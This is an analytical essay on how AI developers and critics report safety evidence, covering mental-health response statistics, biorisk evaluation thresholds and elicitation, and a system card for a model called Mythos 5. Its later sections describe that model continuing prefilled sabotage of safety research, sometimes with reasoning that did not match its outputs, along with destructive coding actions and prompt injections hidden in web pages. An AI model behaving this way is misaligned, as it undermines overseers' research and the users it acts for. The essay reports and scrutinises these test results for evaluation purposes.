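Supplying the base rate doesn't fully solve the problem. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, described a hypothetical gum treatment to 101 dentists. Without treatment, four patients in 100 would lose several teeth. The treatment would prevent one of these four cases, or two with antibiotics. Some dentists saw these benefits expressed as reductions of 25% and 50%. Asked how many patients in 100 would benefit, they most often answered 25 and 50. In this group, 69% greatly overestimated the benefit, compared with 45% of the dentists who saw absolute numbers.

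Most dentists in both groups got at least one answer wrong, and the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the antibiotics. Absolute numbers therefore only partly solve the problem. Still, these dentists were given the base rate and had ten minutes to think about it. OpenAI's subtitle gives no base rate, so a reader may well think the company has fixed 65 to 80 of every 100 conversations about mental health.

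### What the clinicians' verdicts can settle

The 39% figure may also be inaccurate, even though it comes from psychiatrists and psychologists instead of an automated grader. OpenAI reports that these clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses, which it calls "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two people who each approve 70% of responses at random will agree 58% of the time.

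Disagreement of this size can hide much of a real improvement. Suppose that 20% of GPT-4o's responses and 4% of the new model's were truly undesirable, a fall of 80%. If each clinician misjudges 15% of responses, at random, any two will agree 74.5% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. The clinicians would record failure rates of 29.0% and 17.8%, a fall of 39%. The published figure is thus compatible with an improvement twice as large, but also with a true fall of about 39%, if the clinicians disagreed mostly about borderline responses and their errors cancelled out.

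Readers also can't work out the margin of error, because it depends on the missing absolute rates. If the 677 responses were split evenly between the two models and GPT-4o failed 40% of the time, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from 23% to 51%. If GPT-4o failed 10% of the time, the interval would run from a 3% increase to a 64% reduction, and the clinicians' review would be weak evidence of any improvement. Including both models' failure rates in the blog post would have settled this.

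### A campaign group's test of GPT-5

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published the report *The Illusion of AI Safety*. CCDH sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* calls GPT-5 "demonstrably a step backwards". MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises the finding as "significantly more harmful responses".

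CCDH gave absolute numbers and a clear baseline, which is more than OpenAI did for its production figures. But the 9-point gap has a 95% interval of about −3 to +22 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. By that calculation, the test does not show that GPT-5 was worse.

Both models answered the same prompts, so a comparison prompt by prompt would be fairer. GPT-5 must have failed at least eleven prompts that GPT-4o handled safely. If there were no prompts that GPT-4o failed and GPT-5 handled safely, the interval would be 4 to 14 points and the decline would look real. If there were eleven, the lower end would reach zero. GPT-5 did worse in all of CCDH's examples. In one, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note to a teenager's parents, and GPT-5 wrote it. But CCDH chose these examples to illustrate a decline, so they don't show how often GPT-5 did better.

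An earlier CCDH test suggests that the overall rate also varies for other reasons. In August 2025 the group published results for ChatGPT in which 638 of 1,200 responses (also 53%) were harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. Given the publication date, the group had probably tested a model older than GPT-5. The 1,200 responses appear to come from only 60 prompts, since Education Week (2025) describes a design in which three invented 13-year-olds asked 20 questions each. The figure is therefore much less precise than one based on 1,200 separate questions.

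CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%, according to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. That difference is far too large to be chance, and CCDH accuses OpenAI of trading safety for engagement. The figures show that GPT-5 habitually ended its answers with an offer or a question. Whether this did harm depends on what it offered, since a chatbot can also prolong a conversation to help somebody find a counsellor. In its August report, CCDH wrote that only "some" of the follow-up suggestions encouraged further engagement on harmful topics.

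In response to the report, OpenAI told the *Guardian* that the test did not reflect its early October update and that CCDH had used the API, through which programmers access a model, instead of the ChatGPT app. Both objections have some merit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says that the API gives direct access to the "thinking" version of GPT-5, so CCDH may have tested a different model from the default one in the October figures. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four chatbots, also treats the API and the consumer app as separate systems.

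The result is still relevant despite the reply, because other companies build products on the API and people in distress use those too. CCDH tested the model from before the update, so its findings don't contradict the claim that responses improved in October. They are relevant to the comparison OpenAI left out, between the first GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but they don't settle it.

### Independent clinical tests

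*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, by Elaine Shen and colleagues, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, provides better evidence on that comparison. The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, and a matching ordinary message for each. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent all of them to the paid version of GPT-5, to GPT-4o and to the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each response as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

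All three versions did much worse on psychotic messages than on ordinary ones. The odds of a worse rating were 9 times as high with GPT-5 (95% interval 4 to 21), 14 times as high with GPT-4o (6 to 37) and 43 times as high with the free version (18 to 113). Although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer than GPT-4o, the intervals for the two models overlap heavily, and Amandeep Jutla, who worked on the study, said the team saw no difference between them (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*).

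These results need the same care as OpenAI's. The 26 in Dolan's headline is a ratio of odds from the study's main analysis, which compared the versions with one another. If 10% of responses to ordinary messages were inappropriate, odds 26 times as high would mean a rate of about 74% for psychotic messages, roughly seven times as high. The May 2026 headline also uses the present tense, although the researchers had tested the chatbot more than eight months earlier, before the October update. Unlike OpenAI, however, the researchers released their ratings of all 474 responses. According to the study's open data set, the team rounded towards the more favourable verdict when the two main raters differed, so the scores lean in ChatGPT's favour.

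Since the August GPT-5 was OpenAI's baseline, the study supports the company's view that there was a lot to fix. Evidence on the models that followed is mostly favourable. A laboratory at MIT, which had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users, found the new model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of hospital records, cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. GPT-5.4 also scores lower than GPT-4o on two measures of delusion-linked behaviour in *DelusionEval* (2026), an independent benchmark. However, in November 2025 a psychiatrist and a psychologist role-playing patients found that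 ChatGPT-5 encouraged delusions, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, though a handful of role-plays can't establish a rate.

Many of these tests, like OpenAI's, may miss harm that develops gradually. The worst reported cases developed over weeks of conversation, and Jutla points out that testing single messages may therefore understate the danger. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises both single-prompt studies and automated grading for being unable to detect gradual deterioration. OpenAI did test long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and reports that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in them, again on a test set it created itself.

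### Steven Adler's demand for proof

Outsiders can repeat a test with prompts, but only OpenAI can measure what happens in its production traffic. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company, raised this problem in a *New York Times* essay the day after the announcement (also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*). Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions, including one on erotica for adults. Adler wrote that if the company truly believed it was ready, "it should prove it". One family was already suing OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, and state lawsuits came later.

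Adler complained specifically that OpenAI had left out historical comparisons. He was right about the shares of users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or emotional reliance. OpenAI published these for only one period, so readers could not tell whether they were rising or falling. The complaint is less fair to the figures on the model's responses, which do compare October with August, though without the underlying rates.

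As a remedy, Adler proposed a regular public report on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety problems. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier post in which Adler warned that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A fixed schedule would at least stop a company from waiting for good results before it publishes. But the schedule would be of little use if the definitions changed between reports, and OpenAI has already cautioned that its future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

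## Reports on biological risk that do not explain their conclusions

To assess biological risk, developers test a model's knowledge and skills and infer from its scores what a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI could estimate how often ChatGPT mishandled conversations about psychosis because such conversations happen every week, but nobody can count biological weapons built with a chatbot's help in the same way.

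A developer has to connect the scores to a threshold for this argument to work. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Exam questions can't measure that help directly, because it depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory. The developer therefore needs to explain which scores would be evidence that a model had crossed the threshold, and why.

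Low scores can be stronger evidence than high ones. If a model fails questions that are much easier than the real task, it very probably can't help with the real task either. But a model that answers them all correctly may still be little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example of good practice. Before testing, a developer declares that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A score of 60% or more would be weak evidence that it has them, and would lead to further tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes preliminary warning signs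 from confirmed risks.

### What score would have made o3 dangerous?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, an internal advisory group reviewed the results and determined that neither model had reached the High level. The company said that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. It reported four tests:

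| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | None stated | Above 20% in every category, with the test "reaching saturation" |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average: 40% | All models scored higher, including the older GPT-4o |
| Laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 19 scientists with PhDs: median 42%, consensus 54% | One version of o3 beat the median, and none beat the consensus |
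| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert: 63%, consensus: 80% | o3 beat the 80th percentile but not the consensus |

Whether these scores are alarming depends on which humans the model has to beat. On the last test, o3 outscored about four in five experts with PhDs, but on the last two it scored below the experts' consensus. OpenAI never said what threshold it used, but it can't have been the average human score on the virology test, because GPT-4o had already beaten that.

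The protocol test also has too few questions to distinguish between the possible thresholds. By the usual formula, a score of 48% on 108 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 57%, which includes both the experts' median score and their consensus score. OpenAI warns that its published intervals can be too narrow because they reflect only how much the model's answers vary between attempts.

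Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring website AI Lab Watch, criticised this way of reporting in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that o3's results seem to suggest a dangerous capability and "certainly don't seem to rule it out". He overstated the case by writing that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on three of the four tests, since no model beat the consensus on two of those three. His main complaint still stands, because if OpenAI had named the consensus as its threshold, readers could have checked that o3 was below it and watched for the first model to reach it.

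The same problem affects the card's conclusion about hacking. OpenAI says that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. The model solved 59% of them when given 12 attempts at each, but OpenAI doesn't say what percentage would have been sufficient.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at the other two companies. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended testing by experts, but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons. The company gave thresholds for many individual tests, but mostly did not explain them or say which tests determined its conclusion.

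Anthropic also said that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had released with stronger protections because Opus 4 might be dangerous. But a less capable model could still be dangerous. Anthropic had also said that an earlier model scored too high on one set of biology tests for them to rule anything out. According to Stein-Perlman, it reported the same tests for Claude 4 without mentioning this.

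### Elicitation

A low score rules out a capability only if the testers got the model's best performance. Models do worse when they lack the right tools, stop too early or format an answer incorrectly, and determined users can fix all of these problems. Refusals can also be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. The versions of o3 that OpenAI was preparing to release refused every question about operational planning, so OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to respond even to unsafe requests.

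Even with these precautions, OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". This seriously weakens any claim that a model is not dangerous, which requires an upper bound. Unless the company describes how it elicited the model's capabilities, a reader can't tell how far apart the two bounds might be.

A model's test score can be far below what it would get with better elicitation. In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, which he admits are cherry-picked, outside researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and a score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, but the low scores Meta reported were not enough to establish this. In another example, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks and the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, though METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.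 Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. But the gap was ten times the improvement that Anthropic reported between its two models.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

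If a model succeeds on 10% of single attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman considers multiple attempts more realistic because people can often pick the best of several outputs. Programmers can do this by running the code, but a novice in a laboratory may have no way to tell which of ten protocols is right. The single-attempt score may therefore be more accurate for the threat that OpenAI's High level describes, though it is probably too low for experts.

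### The STREAM standard

STREAM is meant to give readers enough information to judge such matters for themselves. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report |
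|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3) | The capability and threat concerned; the results that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the marking scheme was made and checked; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed; for automated graders, the model used, the process and any comparison with other graders |
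| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to get the best performance |
| Performance (3) | Typical and best scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how testers got their best work; or else why there were none, and another point of comparison |
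| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have proved it wrong; forecasts for future models; the time allowed for review before release; notable disagreements |

A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Developers may withhold dangerous details without losing points if they show them to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. A high score means only that a reader can assess the tests, so a developer could report a badly designed test in full, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still score well.

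In October 2025, three of STREAM's creators used it to compare the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that the companies had published that spring (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on its protocol test but only 8 of 22 on its long-form questions. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google's it was 5 of 19.

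Each company had reported something useful that another had left out. Google gave margins of error for its virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't. OpenAI clearly explained how it had made the protocol test harder by removing the multiple-choice options. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. However, it gave no sample question from a private set of 33 about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

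Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and showed steady progress between them. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. On one test, the comparison is unfair to the experts because they had answered a harder version.

The format of a test can also hide progress. On the multiple-choice version of the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

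Seven of the criteria were not met, even partly, by any of the three companies. The companies gave no sample questions and no full account of elicitation, and they did not say what concrete results would have proved their conclusions wrong. Stein-Perlman made this last criticism too, but here it comes from a systematic comparison. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a fixed score. They suggest that it could still publish, in advance, an example of results that would change its conclusion.

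All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose the reports because they were among the most detailed available. They sent their draft assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. They warn that their grades involve judgement. The totals give every criterion the same weight, although a missing sample question matters much less than a missing threshold.

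*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) covers many more documents but has less information about the large companies. Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, alignment and test results on a three-point scale. Only 38.1% were well supported, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

These claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. The large system cards are a different kind of document, so the 26.3% does not estimate how many of OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety claims have good support. Mahule's interval for the overall figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, is almost exactly what the usual formula gives for 412 independent claims. But several claims came from each document, so they may not be independent,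 and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### From inability to safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic stopped arguing that its best model could not help with biological weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic later explained that, as scores improved, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

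OpenAI soon did the same. In June one of its safety leaders told Axios that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In July it launched an agent that could browse the web and use a computer, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT agent* system card describes this as a precaution taken without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

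Both companies had changed how they responded when tests left doubt about a dangerous capability. OpenAI had classed o3 below the High level and released it, although its tests did not clearly rule the capability out. With the agent, the company treated the same kind of doubt as a reason to add protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a High model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The unexplained threshold therefore became less important, since readers now had to judge whether safeguards would stop the model from helping a novice, rather than whether it was able to.

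That claim requires different evidence. A reader needs to know whether the filters cover the right requests, how easily people can get around them, who is exempt, and whether a thief could copy the model and run it without them. A high blocking rate is not enough. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and somebody rewords the same request 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, the probability that at least one gets through is 63%. If the company closes the account after ten blocked requests, the probability falls to about 10% with the same filter.

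Safeguards can also change after the developer has published the system card. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, and the model then blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still barred sensitive work such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the lifted blocks were false alarms, users gained a lot with little loss of safety, but the 85% figure doesn't measure how many were. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its card for Fable 5.1 that the new model had "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". It did not specify there whether it meant the safeguards at launch or the looser ones from August.

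Outside testing can expose a model's weaknesses before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the OpenAI model rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when the external filters were off, and that OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused.

### Thresholds in recent cards

Companies still claim that their models lack certain dangerous abilities, but the claims now concern a higher threshold. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the question is now whether they have reached the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests that bear on High, tests that bear on Critical, and tests that are only informational. It also labels some new tests as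 exploratory, including one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). McCaslin and colleagues had asked for this kind of labelling because readers otherwise can't tell which scores matter to the decision.

Google has changed its reporting even more since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about twelve pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including an assessment against Google's own threshold, outside testing and a check for whether the model deliberately underperformed. Google describes its elicitation separately, and tests how much its safeguards cover and how well they resist attack.

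Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the predecessors of its current models, shows how much published thresholds can help a reader understand a company's conclusions. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons (CB-2). For CB-1, it says which test scores it would consider notable. On two long virology tasks, the cutoff was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the cutoff was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. The model scored well below the cutoff on a third test, which Anthropic considers a poor guide to real ability and plans to drop. Anthropic concludes that the model may have crossed CB-1 and treats it as if it had.

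Anthropic bases its conclusion about CB-2 on weaknesses that experts noticed in Mythos 5.1, and describes the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. The model did better than three-quarters of the 57 human participants on a biological design test and exceeded Anthropic's line on a prediction test. But experts noticed that it rarely had new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles, sometimes misreported published findings and presented guesses as estimates. Anthropic's reasons are specific, and it explains much more than OpenAI did for o3, but it doesn't say how far the weaknesses would have to shrink before it changed its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a revision to the CB-2 threshold, so readers who compare cards from different months need to check that the definition is the same.

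In contrast, one result in the card is evidence that the model is getting close to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. However, five teams are very few, and the specialists kept a slight advantage.

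The experts also mostly worked with an earlier version of the model that had its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hasn't crossed CB-2, but criticises the company for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it zero. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on whom the company hires. The reviewers also suspect that the design test didn't draw out the model's full ability, and they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They want an independent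 body to examine the unpublished evidence, because readers can't repeat the expert judgements that decided the conclusion.

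## The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards around hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners. Anthropic described the model's safety in a paragraph of the launch post, a two-page executive summary at the front of the system card, and the rest of the card's 319 pages. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", Anthropic's best public model until then.

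A Norwegian research group, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Simula institute, thought this too reassuring. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, three things had got worse. The model was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions, and worse at handling self-harm. CAISS accepts that Anthropic reported all three in the card, but says the company did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

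The charge can be checked by following each result up from the body of the card.

| Subject | Body of the card | Executive summary | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Charts for several dozen measures | "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview" | "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" |
| Destructive actions while coding | More frequent than with Opus 4.8, and wider in effect | Still happen "sometimes" | Nothing separate |
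| Sabotage of safety research | Continued more often than by three earlier models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hidden instructions in web pages | Succeeded more often than with two earlier models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Long conversations about self-harm | Scores and examples | "some regressions", without scores | Nothing |

The system card describes its results on destructive actions more mildly in its summaries than in its body. Anthropic took coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point and let each model continue. The body of the card calls the result "an apparent regression in this domain". The list of key findings describes the rate as "somewhat higher" than for Opus 4.8, and the executive summary makes no comparison. Such behaviour was rare, though, and Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions even in a test designed to provoke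 it.

### The sabotage test

The "seven times" figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5. UK AISI had the model work as a research agent on AI safety projects and looked for attempts to sabotage the research. The model made none on its own. The testers then gave it an invented record, called a prefill, of a job in which it seemed to have already begun the sabotage, and watched whether it would go on. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

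Mythos 5's rate is therefore seven times that of Mythos Preview and 14 times that of the two Opus models. Both ratios apply only when somebody has written the start of the sabotage into the model's history. Simula's summary leaves out this condition and the rates, and says only that the model is worse than "the older versions". A reader could easily think that Mythos 5 often sabotages research of its own accord. Like OpenAI's 65–80% figure, the criticism gives a relative change without the rate it started from.

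The ratio is also imprecise. Rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 5.4 to 9.7, since the reported 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. UK AISI's statement in the card does not give the number of tests. With 100 tests on each model, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be 1.6 to 30, and with 1,000 it would be about 4 to 11. UK AISI calls the increase significant, so there probably was one.

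Anthropic and UK AISI disagree somewhat about how much the result matters. Anthropic says it does not "consider this actively dangerous", because the history was artificial and earlier models had shown similar results in other prefilled tests. Its own audit partly supports the comparison with earlier models. Mythos 5 was about as easy to lead astray with a prefill as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, but easier than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8.

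UK AISI agrees that a model that continues sabotage in a test may never do so in real use, but it still calls the increase "noteworthy". A model might start misbehaving for another reason, such as misunderstanding the user, and a tendency to continue would then make things worse. One misbehaving copy could also draw in others by feeding them a misleading history. Some of the continued sabotage was covert. When the invented history included reasoning and Mythos 5 continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its outputs in 69% of cases, compared with 68% for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was therefore about as secretive as Mythos Preview when it continued, but it continued far more often.

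Anthropic printed UK AISI's conclusions at length, including the limits of the tests. The 14% figure is on page 130, and the list of key findings at the start of the alignment chapter, thirty pages earlier, mentions the result in words. The executive summary omits it but cites two outside evaluators whose results were favourable or agreed with Anthropic's own.

That looks like selective reporting, but Anthropic also left out UK AISI's favourable finding that Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of the earlier models. The launch post does include an unfavourable finding from UK AISI, that the institute had made progress towards a general method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards.

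### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. The executive summary says Mythos 5 "performs broadly comparably" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on attacks of this kind. It gives the coding and computer-use tests as examples, and adds that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. All of this is accurate, but the summary leaves out a test Anthropic ran on web browsing.

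| Successful attacks | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Coding, no safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% | Yes |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% | Yes |
| Browsing, no safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% | No |
| Browsing, safeguards then in use | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |
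| Browsing, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% | No |

*(All figures are for models using extended reasoning.)*

With the safeguards then in use, attackers succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. They succeeded at least once in 25 of the 129 test environments, compared with five for Opus 4.8. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples puts the gap between 8 and 23 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic had already built better safeguards that stopped every attack on Mythos 5, but it was still "planning to deploy" them when it published the card.

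The body of the card is also inconsistent on this point. A few pages before the browsing results, Anthropic calls Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, and the public Opus 4.8 did much better than it on browsing when safeguards were in use.

The benchmark Anthropic singled out in the summary is probably the least informative of these tests. The company says its models have scored at or near the best possible result on it for several releases, and warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It prefers tests in which the attackers adapt. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview in all three of its adaptive tests.

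CAISS is right about this regression and about how Anthropic presented it. But Simula's summary doesn't mention that Mythos 5 was a large improvement on Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use.

### Self-harm

The charge is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic used the word "regressions" in the executive summary. In long conversations about self-harm, without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 61% for Opus 4.8.

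Each of the two Mythos scores has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, which suggests about 50 conversations per model. The 16-point fall therefore has an interval of roughly −3 to +35, so judging by the scores alone, it could be due to chance. Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and thought the new model was slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which is clinically contested advice, and was more likely to give users a diagnosis they had not mentioned, but it responded better to hopelessness.

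In the app, Fable 5 scored 96% and Opus 4.8 scored 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the app's instructions before the release to deal with these faults, and says in the summary that this "largely" dealt with them. That is a fair description for users of the app, except that the model still sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, which the new instructions did less to stop. The instructions do not protect people who use products that other companies build on the model. Anthropic encourages those companies to add similar instructions, but readers of the card cannot tell how many do.

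### Why the average hardly moved

The launch post's claim is based on an automated audit. A second model, acting as investigator, tested Mythos 5 in about 1,450 scenarios. Another instance of Mythos 5 then did the same, and a judge model scored the resulting 2,900 or so investigations on a scale from 1 to 10. The overall level of misaligned behaviour is the average of these scores.

An average like this can hide a large change in a small part of the test. The audit had 86 scenarios built from real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic and its safety work. If the scores on those 86 had worsened by a full point and all the others had stayed the same, the average would have moved by 0.06 points. A small improvement elsewhere would have cancelled that out. The average did not include UK AISI's sabotage test or the browsing test. The overall level of misaligned behaviour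 can therefore be "similar to that of Opus 4.8" even though one unpleasant behaviour rose fourteenfold.

"Similar" is well supported, but "low" is harder to defend because Anthropic warns in the card that the absolute scores depend as much on the choice of scenarios as on how worrying the model is, and that they are useful "primarily for comparing models".

The comparison with Opus 4.8 suited most readers of the post, who had been using that model, but it was less useful to the vetted partners. Anthropic was inviting them to upgrade from Mythos Preview and did not tell them in the post that the new model had scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos Preview.

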